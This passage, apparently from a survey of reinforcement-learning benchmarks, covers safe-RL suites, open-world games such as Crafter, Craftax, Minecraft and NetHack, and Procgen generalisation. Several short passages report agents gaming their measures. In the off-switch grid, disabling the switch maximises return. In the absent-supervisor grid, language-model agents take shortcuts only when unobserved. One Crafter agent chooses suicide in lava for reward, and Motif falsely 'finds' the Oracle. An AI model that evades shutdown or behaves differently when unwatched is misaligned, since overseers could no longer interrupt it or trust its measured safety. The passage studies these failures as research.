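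The table does not reliably separate safe methods from unsafe ones, because many of the results depend on tiny margins. PPO-Lagrangian failed only on Circle at Level 1, where its average cost was 25.3. On Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS had the highest reward, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Even with ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval on that task extended about 5% either side of the average. For a cost near 25, that is more than one unit, or several times the margin that decided the result.

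Some wins also mean little. P3O won Lift at Level 3 with a reward of 0.1 because every other method that met the limit scored 0.0. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, won Height at Level 1 and Pathway at Level 2 because its cost stays under 25 there anyway. FOCOPS was safe on all the locomotion tasks, where a robot that hardly moves rarely exceeds the speed limit, but on Pathway it earned about a tenth of what P3O earned at Level 1.

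Tuning matters at least as much as the choice of method. PPO limits how far an update can shift the probability of an action, and CRAX's default limit is 30%. In a separate test on Push at Level 1, with three seeds and 300 million steps, lowering this limit to 10% raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81. PPO-PID and P3O improved to about the same level, and all three moved from below to above FOCOPS, which scored 50 and doesn't use this setting. Of the three, only PPO-Lagrangian stayed strictly under the cost limit, so this one change would have ranked it first on this task, although it had looked too cautious in the main comparison.

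The half-width of the confidence interval, averaged over the Level 1 tasks, fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then fell more slowly. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

The comparison also covers only the end of training. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) had the more ambitious aim of agents that "respect safety constraints while training", so that a car could learn to avoid accidents without having any. An appendix to *CRAX* reports violations during training for four of the methods. P3O, which won the main comparison, violated the limit the most of the four on every Level 1 task except Circle. On Velocity, its cost during training exceeded the limit by an average of more than the limit itself, although its final policy was well within it. These violations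 could decide which method to use for a robot that learns on a factory floor, though they hardly matter for one that learns in simulation.

### What an average lets through

A policy whose costs in four episodes are 0, 0, 0 and 96 has an average cost of 24, so it passes a limit of 25. Another policy incurs a cost of 26 in every episode and fails. Whether the first is safer depends on what the cost represents. The average is the right thing to limit if the cost represents wear on a gearbox, but if it represents contact with a person, an owner would want to know about the episode with a cost of 96.

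Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive cost limit makes no sense where any cost represents a catastrophe, since no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. They set the limit to zero, which requires a policy never to enter an unsafe state. Because an average can hide individual violations, they also report two other measures. Safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation, and safe reward is the average return with every unsafe episode counted as zero.

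Existing methods work poorly when the cost limit is zero. A Lagrange multiplier falls only when the cost is below the limit, and cost can't be below zero, so the multiplier can never fall. If it starts small, training may end before it is large enough to enforce safety. If it starts large, the agent becomes too cautious and stays that way. Another method, CPO, uses the whole update to reduce cost as fast as possible whenever the cost is over the limit. This can stop the agent from learning the task. For example, if a corridor leads to a room that contains both a prize and a hole, the quickest way for an untrained agent to reduce its cost is to stop entering the corridor, and it then never learns to walk around the hole. Wagner and colleagues prove that something like this can happen in a small example.

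The proposed method, SB-TRPO, first calculates the largest reduction in cost that one small update could achieve. It then requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in the experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. In environments with finitely many states, an idealised version provably converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. The practical version relies on approximations and has a weaker guarantee.

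They compared it with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and a limit of zero for all the methods that need one. These are some of the results for the Point robot on the goal task at Level 2:

| Method | Average cost | Episodes with no violation | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 17 | 79% | 0.1 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 17 | 81% | −1.8 |
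| CPO | 9 | 86% | −1.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |

The top three rows have nearly the same average cost, 17 or 18, which is within the usual limit of 25. Yet between a fifth and a third of their episodes contained a violation. The average cost divided by the share of unsafe episodes, a rough measure of how severe those episodes were, is about 56 for SB-TRPO and about 90 for PPO with a PID multiplier. SB-TRPO broke the rules more often but less severely, which the average cost alone doesn't show.

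SB-TRPO's advantage was doing useful work while staying fairly safe. CPO was safer, but its safe reward was negative, which is worse than standing still. On easier tasks, such as driving the Car robot in a circle or keeping Hopper under a speed limit, SB-TRPO completed 98% to 100% of episodes without a violation. On the four harder tasks, goal and push with both the Point and Car robots, it completed only 66% to 79% without one. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment, and their work doesn't address safety during training.

 

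They also gave the other methods a limit of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, these methods used up the allowance and became much less safe, with little gain in reward. Still, zero isn't always the right limit. Wagner and colleagues accept positive limits for things like battery use, and *CRAX* gives the example of self-driving cars, which can't avoid every risk because pedestrians are unpredictable. The dispute is mostly about what a unit of cost represents, which is unclear when the hazard is a simulated circle on a floor. Reporting the share of episodes with no cost alongside the average cost would be useful to both sides.

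### Learning from a camera

Most of these results come from agents that receive lidar readings or exact joint positions. When *CRAX* replaced these with 64-by-64-pixel images, no method, not even plain PPO, learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks. On Goal, Push and Circle at Level 1, rewards fell with a camera on the robot and fell further with an external one. The cost limit also became harder to meet.

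Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, built a suite designed for vision-based agents in the engine of the video game Doom. They objected that the camera tasks in Safety-Gymnasium are essentially two-dimensional, with hazards that stay still or follow fixed paths. Their own six tasks require more judgement. Depending on the task, the agent carries weapons without exceeding its capacity, collects health items among harmful ones, fires rockets at moving targets near bystanders, jumps between platforms over lava, climbs down a cave without a long fall, or detonates barrels away from anyone nearby.

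Tomilin and colleagues tested six of the methods that later appeared in *CRAX*, with five seeds each. On the rocket task at Level 1, plain PPO had a reward of 78.6 and a safety cost of 41, while PPO-PID had a reward of 43.3 and a cost of 5. At Level 3, PPO-PID's reward fell to 14.5 and its cost was again 5. Tomilin and colleagues judged PPO-PID the most effective method overall, although it came first in only one comparison in *CRAX*.

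Part of the difficulty is perceptual. Colouring each type of object uniformly raised PPO-PID's reward on the weapons task by 21%, and giving plain PPO the distance to every pixel raised its reward in the cave by 34%. A low score on a vision suite may therefore reflect poor perception more than a poor method for handling constraints. Tomilin and colleagues caution that Doom lacks realistic physics, so the learned behaviour wouldn't carry over directly to a real machine.

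### Moving a constrained agent

One approach is to train an agent where its mistakes are harmless before moving it to an environment where they matter. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied an early version of this approach with a camera-guided robot that avoids obstacles.

The order of training can affect results. In one appendix, *CRAX* trains plain PPO on a Level 3 task, then hands its network to a safe method for the second half of training. This helped on Pathway, where agents trained directly had been too cautious to use their budget. It made no difference on Goal, and on Reach every method except FOCOPS then broke the limit, apparently because the unsafe behavior was hard to unlearn. Working up through the three levels helped on Pathway and Height, and for most methods on Reach. *HASARD* reports a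 similar benefit on its hardest health-item task, where PPO-PID earned 18.8 after working up through the levels and 6.7 when it started there, with the same total training. All of these results involve transfer between versions of one task, which is much easier than transfer to a new domain.

*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) studies transfer to an environment with different physics. It builds on *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), in which one agent, the guide, learns to move about safely without any task. Its only reward is a bonus for covering distance, without which it would learn to stand still. In the new environment, a second agent, the student, learns the task. The student acts until it incurs a safety cost, and the guide then takes over for the rest of the episode.

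Zubia and colleagues disturb the guide's actions during training, either with random noise or with an adversary that tries to maximize the safety cost. The idea is that slippery floors and heavier loads have much the same effect as a disturbed action. They prove that a guide that is safe under a wide enough range of physics in the first environment will also be safe in the second. The proof assumes that both environments have the same actions, that the agent can translate the new states into old ones without losing information about safety, and that the new physics lie within a bounded range. It doesn't establish how much noise is enough, and there may be no guide that meets its safety condition.

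In their experiments, guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs, and some transferred with no violations. However, the handover rule brings in the guide only after the first cost, which is too late if that cost is a serious crash. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach to moving policies from simulation to physical robots, training them with pessimistic assumptions about how the two differ.

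### Hazards that a navigation cost leaves out

A cost can cover only the damage its designer thought of. In Safety Gym, the designer would have assigned a cost to pushing the box into the corner. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that avoids irreversible damage in general, including damage that nobody has listed. A robot that always avoids Safety Gym's hazards and vases hasn't been tested on whether it avoids unlisted damage.

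Severity is another difficulty. A designer can assign a larger cost to a worse event, but a limit on the average cost still permits any event with a finite cost if it is rare enough. With a limit of 25, a fatal collision with a cost of 1,000 is allowed once every 40 episodes if the other 39 incur no cost.

Other hazards are not tied to a location. In the off-switch grid, the agent's route passes through a square where, half the time, the environment freezes it until the episode ends. A button disables the interruption but lies off the direct route. An agent that ignores the button reaches the goal half the time with a return of 42 and otherwise gets −100, for an average of −29. An agent that presses it always gets 38, so maximising return means disabling the off switch. Penalising the button press would fix this grid, but Leike and colleagues want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption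 by any means, and a set of forbidden squares can't specify that.

The hardest case for any cost signal is an agent that behaves well only when someone is measuring. In the absent-supervisor grid, taking a shortcut is punished only if a supervisor is present, which the agent can see. A hidden measure includes the punishment either way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, the agents averaged 25.8 points of visible reward on this grid but only 12.3 on the hidden measure. If a robot's cost came from a supervisor's reports, a policy that took the shortcut only when unobserved would record zero cost and pass even the strictest limit.

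## Open-world games

The robots in safety suites mostly repeat one skill, such as driving to a target, for a whole episode. Survival and exploration games test whether an agent can learn many skills and use them in an order that works. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. To make one, it needs wood, coal and iron, and it must be near a table and a furnace. It also needs a stone pickaxe to mine the iron, and a wooden one to mine the stone. Meanwhile, it has to eat, drink, sleep and fight off zombies. It can succeed by doing these things in many different orders.

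Small failure rates compound over a long chain of stages. Suppose a game has eight stages, each reachable only from the one before. An agent that gets through each stage 90% of the time finishes 0.9⁸, or 43%, of its games. At 50% per stage it finishes one game in 256, so a reward given only for finishing would leave it almost nothing to learn from. Most of these games therefore also reward steps along the way, and most of their scores count those steps.

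### Crafter and its score

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter as a single game that tests many abilities. The agent sees a small image of the nine-by-seven squares around it, with its inventory underneath, and chooses among 17 actions. Every episode takes place on a new map and ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode. It also gains 0.1 for every health point it regains and loses 0.1 for every health point it loses.

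Return is therefore close to a count of achievements. The official score is different:

S = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed achievement i. This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single achievement at 0% doesn't pull the whole score down to zero.

Two agents with the same average success rate of 50% can get very different scores. An agent that always completes the same 11 achievements and never completes the other 11 scores √101 − 1, or about 9. An agent that completes each of the 22 in half of its episodes scores 50. The formula strongly favours breadth, as Hafner intended. Raising the diamond rate from 0% to 1% adds about 13 times as much to the score as raising the wood rate from 90% to 95%.

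The choice between score and return can decide whether an agent counts as better than people:

| Player | Training steps | Score | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 50.5 | 14.3 |
| PPO | 1 million | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| DreamerV2 | 1 million | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| DreamerV3, largest version | 10 million | 39.6 | 15.4 |
| EMERALD | 10 million | 58.1 | 16.8 |

DreamerV3 had a higher return than the human experts but a much lower score, because it never made an iron tool or found a diamond. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) introduced EMERALD, the first agent to pass the human score. Like DreamerV3, it trains inside a learned model of the game.

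The table mixes two protocols. Hafner allows a million steps and counts every training episode, including the early ones. Burchi and Timofte trained for ten times as long and tested the finished agent on 256 episodes. Human experts still did better on the hardest achievement, finding a diamond in 12% of episodes, compared with 0.5% for EMERALD. EMERALD scored higher overall partly because the experts often skipped easy achievements. If they had planted saplings, made wooden swords and placed furnaces as often as EMERALD did, their score would have been about 59.

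In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested a PPO agent after 10 billion training steps in a faster copy of Crafter. The agent received the map as data instead of an image. It found a diamond in 35% of 10,000 episodes, but 69% of the episodes ended with it walking into lava. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas a starving agent loses 0.1 reward per health point. Once the agent has collected nearly every achievement, it has little left to gain and some reward to lose, so dying immediately can give a higher return. A penalty of 2 for dying stopped this behaviour and raised success on the two hardest achievements. The Crafter score doesn't include how an episode ends, so the score alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

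### Craftax

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a faster copy of Crafter. PPO reached 90% of the game's maximum reward in a billion training steps, which took 51 minutes on one GPU. Matthews and colleagues concluded that Crafter was too easy without its limit of a million training steps, and built a larger game.

Craftax has nine floors, which the player descends by finding ladders, with a boss fight on the last. The agent receives either an image or 8,268 numbers that describe its surroundings, inventory and health. Each of the 65 achievements is worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, for a total of 226. The values differ because in early experiments with equal rewards, agents that entered the dungeons died quickly and learned to stay out. One of the designers needed about five hours of play to complete everything in one run. The main benchmark allows a billion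 steps, which would take a person more than six years of continuous play.

Agents that learn by trial and error have made slow progress. PPO with memory mastered most of the basic achievements but rarely got past the first dungeon floor, and ten times as much training barely helped. In November 2025, Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues reported in *Multi-Agent Craftax* that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward. On the million-step version of the benchmark, *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports 7.09%.

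*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, November 2026) reports a much higher result from a different kind of agent, a program written by coding agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The finished program makes no calls to a language model. In 2,048 new worlds, it reached the last floor 50.49% of the time, with an average return of 167. That return is about 74% of 226, but Gallego used a different version of the game, with 67 achievements, so the percentages may not be exactly comparable. A later version of the program defeated the boss in 28.37% of worlds.

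In each round, the coding agents proposed a change to the program, then ran the old and new versions in the same worlds with the same random seeds. At first they compared only the results of whole games, and the share of runs reaching the last floor stalled at 0.29%. Gallego then had them work on the share of runs that got from each floor to the next, which raised arrivals at the last floor to 10.45%. After that, they restarted games from saved positions deep in the dungeon so they could test changes to late-game play without replaying the beginning. Averaged over the eight descents, the improvement from 0.29% to 50.49% means the chance of surviving each floor rose from 48% to 92%.

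Many changes that helped the agent on one floor hurt it later. Suppose one way of fetching food succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the agent so weak that it then has a 20% chance of finishing, for an overall chance of 18%. Another succeeds only 80% of the time but leaves the agent with a 50% chance of finishing, for an overall chance of 40%. Gallego found that, among 15 changes in one round, those that helped most with reaching a nearby floor tended to help least with reaching the last one (a rank correlation of −0.71). Another change halved the time the agent spent without water but lowered final arrivals by 2.34 percentage points, because its routes passed guarded water. A count of intermediate achievements can therefore be a poor predictor of whether an agent will finish.

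Gallego's program shows that an agent can get through most of Craftax using only what a player is allowed to observe. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can now get that far. The coding agents could read the game's source code and restore saved games, they weren't limited to a billion steps, and Gallego decided when to change the kind of feedback. The agent that scored 18% had to discover the rules by playing.

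### Minecraft

Minecraft is three-dimensional, and agents usually see it through first-person images. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) describes it as the dominant testbed for agents built on large pretrained models, but also as slow, expensive to run and prone to crashes. Failures are also hard to diagnose because the cause may lie in perception, control, navigation or planning.

Minecraft has no fixed goal, so each suite has to define for itself when a task is complete. In MineRL, which began as a competition in 2019, the best-known task is to obtain a diamond, which the software verifies by checking the agent's inventory. Entrants had a large set of recorded human play and could train for 8 million steps in the game, but no entry found a diamond that year. MineDojo (2022) has thousands of tasks. Software checks the ones with a definite result, such as harvesting an item. For creative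 tasks, such as building something, a model trained on narrated gameplay videos estimates how well video of the agent's play matches the task description.

BASALT, a contest that started in 2021, relies on human judges. Its four tasks, none of which has a reward function, are to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen in a village and build a house in the village's style. Judges watch videos of two players side by side and choose the better one, and the organisers turn these choices into chess-like ratings. People can judge whether a house suits its village, which would be very hard to write as a rule. But every new agent needs new judgements, and the ratings only compare players with one another. In the 2022 contest, human players were rated well above all the submitted agents.

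Diamonds became the standard milestone, and three well-known agents reached it under very different conditions:

| Agent | What it learned from | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (OpenAI, 2022) | 70,000 hours of online video, then its own play | Mouse and keyboard | A diamond in 20% of ten-minute episodes |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Only its own play, 100 million steps | Simplified | At least one diamond in every training run |
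| Dreamer 4 (2025) | About 2,500 hours of recorded human play | Mouse and keyboard | A diamond in 0.7% of one-hour episodes |

DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples, but it had other help. It received a reward for each of 12 milestones, from collecting a log to finding a diamond. It could craft an item with one command, whereas a human player has to arrange ingredients in a menu. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because an agent that is still exploring at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break one.

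Dreamer 4 had neither of these simplifications and didn't play the game during training. It learned a model of Minecraft from the recordings and practised inside that model. Its 0.7% therefore reflects learning from recordings, while DreamerV3's result reflects exploration. These figures don't show which agent would do better under the other's conditions.

The controls matter just as much for language models. Voyager, a language-model agent for Minecraft, writes code that calls Mineflayer, a library that handles movement and mining. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) reports that Mineflayer has about 13,000 lines of code. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which language models crafted complex items more than half the time when they used high-level commands, but never when they had to control each movement.

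### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in text characters. Players descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieve an amulet, return the way they came and survive five harder final levels. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), people often need years to win for the first time, even with the NetHack Wiki. The NetHack Learning Environment, released in 2020, gives the agent the grid of symbols around it, the game's messages, and its character's statistics and inventory.

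Agents are so far from winning NetHack that researchers measure partial progress instead, using the game's own points, the deepest level reached, and smaller tasks such as finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. In a 2021 competition, agents built from handwritten rules beat the neural networks, but no agent of either kind finished the game.

Even a simple partial measure can fail. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent called Motif, which learned from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. Motif appeared to solve the Oracle task, which earlier methods had often failed, but its character was hallucinating, a condition in which NetHack displays creatures as other creatures. The environment checked only whether an Oracle symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded a success when another creature was displayed as the Oracle.

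*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the available actions affect results in NetHack. Fourteen language models played with basic commands, such as single steps, and then with 78 skills written in code, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14, reached the fourth dungeon level in 3% of episodes with basic commands and in 84% with the skills. The average cost of an episode across all the models fell from $4.35 to $0.59, because one decision could cover many moves.

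The skills also helped during training. When Cupiał and colleagues trained two small language models with PPO, the average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times larger with skills than with basic commands, for the same number of updates. But one skill can involve many moves, so the agents with skills may also have seen more of the game. NetHack results are hard to interpret without a description of what a single action could do.

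### BALROG

BALROG tests language models on six text or grid games. In BabyAI, the model follows simple instructions in small rooms, and in Baba Is AI, it solves puzzles by changing the rules. TextWorld is a text adventure. The other three are Crafter, NetHack and MiniHack, which is a set of smaller tasks built from parts of NetHack. Some of the tests give the model an image as well as text.

Each game in BALROG has a score from 0 to 100, and the overall result is their average. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack are scored all or nothing, while TextWorld gives credit for subtasks. The Crafter score is the percentage of milestones that the model achieves. This is an ordinary average, so the two agents that score 9 and 50 on Hafner's formula would both score 50 in BALROG. Crafter scores from BALROG therefore can't be compared with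 those from papers that use Hafner's formula.

For NetHack, BALROG uses records of human games to convert the highest dungeon level and experience level an agent reaches into a percentage, with the start of the game as 0% and winning as 100%. The percentage is roughly the share of human players reaching that point who went on to win, so a score of 2% doesn't mean the model has covered 2% of the dungeon.

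Early scores on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* were very low, at 1.57% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at the time, and 0.37% for GPT-4o. The 14 models that Cupiał and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged 0.69% on the same measure with basic commands and 1.98% with coded skills. Many of those models were small, and GPT-5 was already a year old, so the averages are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

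As with Atari, the average can hide a failure at the hardest game. A model that scored 2 on NetHack and 60 on each of the other five games would average just over 50.

### When the model has read the wiki

An agent that starts from random weights has to discover that a stone pickaxe can mine iron, while a language model has probably read it. Minecraft and NetHack have large wikis, and Minecraft also has many tutorials and videos, so a model may know their rules in detail before its first move. Much less has been written about Crafter, but its recipes resemble Minecraft's.

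Pretraining on text undermines comparisons of how fast agents learn. Crafter limits every algorithm to a million steps, but this limit counts only experience in the game. A language model that needs a thousand steps may have used far more information than an agent that needs a million. Most of that information would come from text written by people who had played for years.

Some methods rely on extra information about the game. SCALAR has a language model read a game manual and propose skills, each with the conditions it needs and the effects it should have. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy for each skill, and the language model corrects its proposals after seeing successful attempts. The resulting agent found a diamond in 88.2% of Craftax-Classic episodes, 1.9 times the rate of the best baseline Zabounidis and colleagues tested. In the full game, it reached the Gnomish Mines,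 the second dungeon floor, in 9.1% of episodes, while the other methods never did. CODE-SHARP goes further by giving the language model the game's source code. These results are useful because many real tasks come with a manual, but they are weaker evidence of how an agent would explore a world that nobody has described.

Knowing the rules isn't enough to play well. GPT-5 had almost certainly read about NetHack in training, yet it almost never reached the fourth level with basic commands. It got there more often when given skills, but these also contained human knowledge, in the form of working procedures for exploring and fighting. A high score can therefore reflect what the model has read, what programmers built into the actions, or what the model worked out during the game, and the score alone isn't enough to separate them.

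Game designers can make some prior knowledge useless. In Craftax, the effects of the coloured potions change at random in every episode, so an agent has to try them and remember what happened. It could learn from a wiki that the effects change, but not which potion is safe in the current episode. Matthews and colleagues included this to test learning within an episode. The total reward also depends on many other things, so the agent's use of potions is a more direct measure of this ability.

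Another approach is to let a model play the same game repeatedly and see whether it improves. Prior knowledge raises its first score, but only learning can explain a steady rise after that. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) applied this approach to Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and as of July had found little evidence that the models learned from experience.

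### Whether one game can stand for many

Hafner argued that a method that does well in Crafter should have a high chance of working in other environments, because the game combines exploration, memory, survival and long-term planning. Crafter also takes far less compute to run than a large suite such as the Atari games.

Craftax gives some reason to doubt that results transfer, even between closely related games. PPO earned 90% of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic but made little progress in Craftax, which grew out of the same game. Matthews and colleagues also tested three methods that reward exploration. None improved on plain PPO, and one made it significantly worse. A method for choosing training levels that had beaten its simpler predecessor in grid mazes did worse than that predecessor in Craftax. In multiplayer versions of Craftax, Al Omari and colleagues found that agents that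 each learned independently sometimes beat a popular method designed for teams. They suspect that such methods are too closely fitted to a few popular environments.

A single game can still show whether an agent can adapt to new goals. Gallego separated the Craftax program into general skills and a strategy for reaching the last floor, then had coding agents write a translator that turns a new goal into a new strategy. One goal was to visit the first dungeon floor, return to the surface, collect six pieces of coal and go down to the second floor with at least two pieces left. On 48 new goals, the translated strategies succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 36% for the original strategy plus a safeguard against spending reserved items. The new goals had up to eight stages, although the coding agents had practised only on goals with two to four.

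That flexibility is real, but it depends entirely on skills written for Craftax, and the goals used only the surface and the first three dungeon floors. The program cannot play NetHack. Crafter's 22 achievements likewise all measure performance in one world, with the same controls and physics. They can show that an agent has broad skills in that world, and a method that fails at most of them probably has a weakness worth fixing. Evidence about other worlds has to come from testing in them, as DeepMind does with SIMA 2, an agent that plays many commercial games.

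## Testing on levels and rules the agent has not seen

Crafter makes a new map for every episode, so an agent can't do well by memorising one. This is procedural generation, in which a program builds the levels instead of a human designer. The program uses a seed to choose the layout, obstacles and background, and the same seed always produces the same level. A researcher can therefore train an agent on levels from seeds 0 to 199 and test it on levels from any other seeds. A generator's full distribution is all the levels it can produce, in the proportions in which it produces them.

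*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun for this kind of test. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the player earns a reward only for reaching the coin.

### Procgen

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, expanded the idea into Procgen, a suite of 16 games that OpenAI first released in 2019. Besides CoinRun, it includes mazes, shooting games and a game about a fish that grows by eating smaller fish. Every game shows the agent a 64-by-64-pixel image and accepts the same 15 actions. There are two modes:

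| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 25 million | 200 million |
| GPU time for PPO, per game | About 3 hours | About 24 hours |

In both modes, the test levels come from the full distribution. A training level could appear among them by chance, but there are so many levels that this hardly matters.

Procgen scores are rescaled like Atari scores, but with different reference points. Zero is the average score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and 1 is roughly the best achievable score. In CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10, the blind agent averages 5, which means it gets the coin in about half the levels, presumably by running and jumping to the right.

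### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each time. With small sets, agents in almost every game did much better on their training levels than on new ones. The gap shrank as the sets grew, but closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. The researchers deliberately set the benchmark's standard training set at 500 levels, near the point where agents begin to generalise, which leaves plenty of room for better algorithms to improve on these results.

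In many games, adding levels eventually raised scores on the training levels too. This is unusual in machine learning, where a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum, because an agent can use what it learns on some levels to make progress on others.

The number of levels also matters in Super Mario Bros. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on sets of generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. All the agents earned rewards for making progress and finishing the level. The "killer" earned extra for defeating enemies, and the "collector" earned extra for picking up coins and power-ups. These are the shares of test levels they won:

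| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

The killer agent did worse with 50,000 levels than with 10,000. Every agent had the same total training time, so more levels meant less practice on each, and Arimura and colleagues suspect that fighting enemies takes more practice to learn. The win rates overstate how reliably the agents win, because a level counts as won if the agent finishes it in any of ten attempts. An agent with a 10% chance on each attempt at every level would win 65% of levels, about the same as the best runner.

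Cobbe and colleagues also tried training on levels in a fixed order. The agent always started on the same first level, moved on when it completed a level, and started again when it failed. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level, but in most games they became competent on the first several. When Cobbe and colleagues then put the levels in a random order, the same agents did very badly because they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

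An Atari game is much like the fixed sequence, because even with sticky actions the agent sees nearly the same screens in the same order every time. A high Atari score is therefore weak evidence that the agent could play a new level of the same game.

### The 2020 competition

The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition based on Procgen in 2020. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 545 people registered and the organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions. Entrants submitted training code instead of trained agents. The organisers ran the finalists' code on the 16 public games and four hidden ones, with 8 million training steps per game, and tested each agent on 1,000 random levels. One track limited training to 200 levels and the other had no limit.

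| Entry | Score with 200 levels | Score with unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.61 (1st) | 0.77 (1st) |
| MSRL | 0.53 (2nd) | 0.67 (7th) |
| João Schapke | 0.44 (8th) | 0.73 (2nd) |
| The organisers' PPO | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The difference between the columns shows how much an entry's score fell when it had only 200 levels to learn from, and this varied a lot between entries. It isn't a generalisation gap, because both scores come from random test levels. Across the ten finalists, the rank correlation between the two tracks was only about 0.3, so how quickly an entry learned from unlimited levels was a poor predictor of how well it learned from 200. Each score is the best of three trials, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

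MSRL's entry still used PPO, but with a larger network, a penalty on large weights and carefully tuned settings. These changes raised the score with 200 levels from 0.20 to 0.53. Data augmentation, which alters the training images to make them more varied, helped some teams but not MSRL.

### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, usually in easy mode, training on the first 200 levels. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests on the full distribution of levels, while *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) excludes the training levels from testing.

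Some of the progress has come from simple changes to the network. The usual network detects visual patterns and passes on how strongly each one appears at each position in the image. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) averaged each pattern's strength over the whole image. Their largest network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the usual design, with 35% fewer parameters. They had the idea after a programming mistake removed most of one layer and the agent still played well. One of the 2020 finalists had already reported that averaging helped.

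Progress has been uneven across games. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Maze and Heist as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, and reports that until recently, methods did barely better than a random walk on them. In Heist, the agent must find coloured keys in a maze and open locks to reach a gem.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared PPO agents with a player that chooses actions at random. After 25 million steps, the agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels of Heist, where random play averaged 3.54. On new levels, the agents averaged 3.00 and random play averaged 3.15, so there was no sign that any of the agents' skill had carried over. The gap of 3.94 between the agents' two scores does not show this on its own, since it could also reflect a partial loss of skill. One network design had a significantly smaller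 gap than another, although both did about as well as chance on new levels.

Scores also depend on whether the agent samples actions from its policy's probabilities or always takes the most likely action. In the digging game Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels when sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. Without sampling, an agent may get stuck in a loop that a random move would break, though Keshari didn't isolate the cause. In another game, FruitBot, always taking the most likely action worked better.

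One of the competition teams had run into the same problem. Its agent got stuck when it always took the most likely action and died early when it sampled from its action probabilities. The team increased the probabilities of the likelier actions, and scores rose in every game. Keshari's audit covers 11 published codebases that test on new levels. All of them sample actions for agents like PPO, but nine do so without an explicit choice in the testing code. Keshari's own agents were weaker than usual, and only three games had the full 25 million steps, so the exact numbers may not apply to better agents. Measuring random play takes only minutes, though, and would make any reported gap easier to interpret.

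### Held-out buildings

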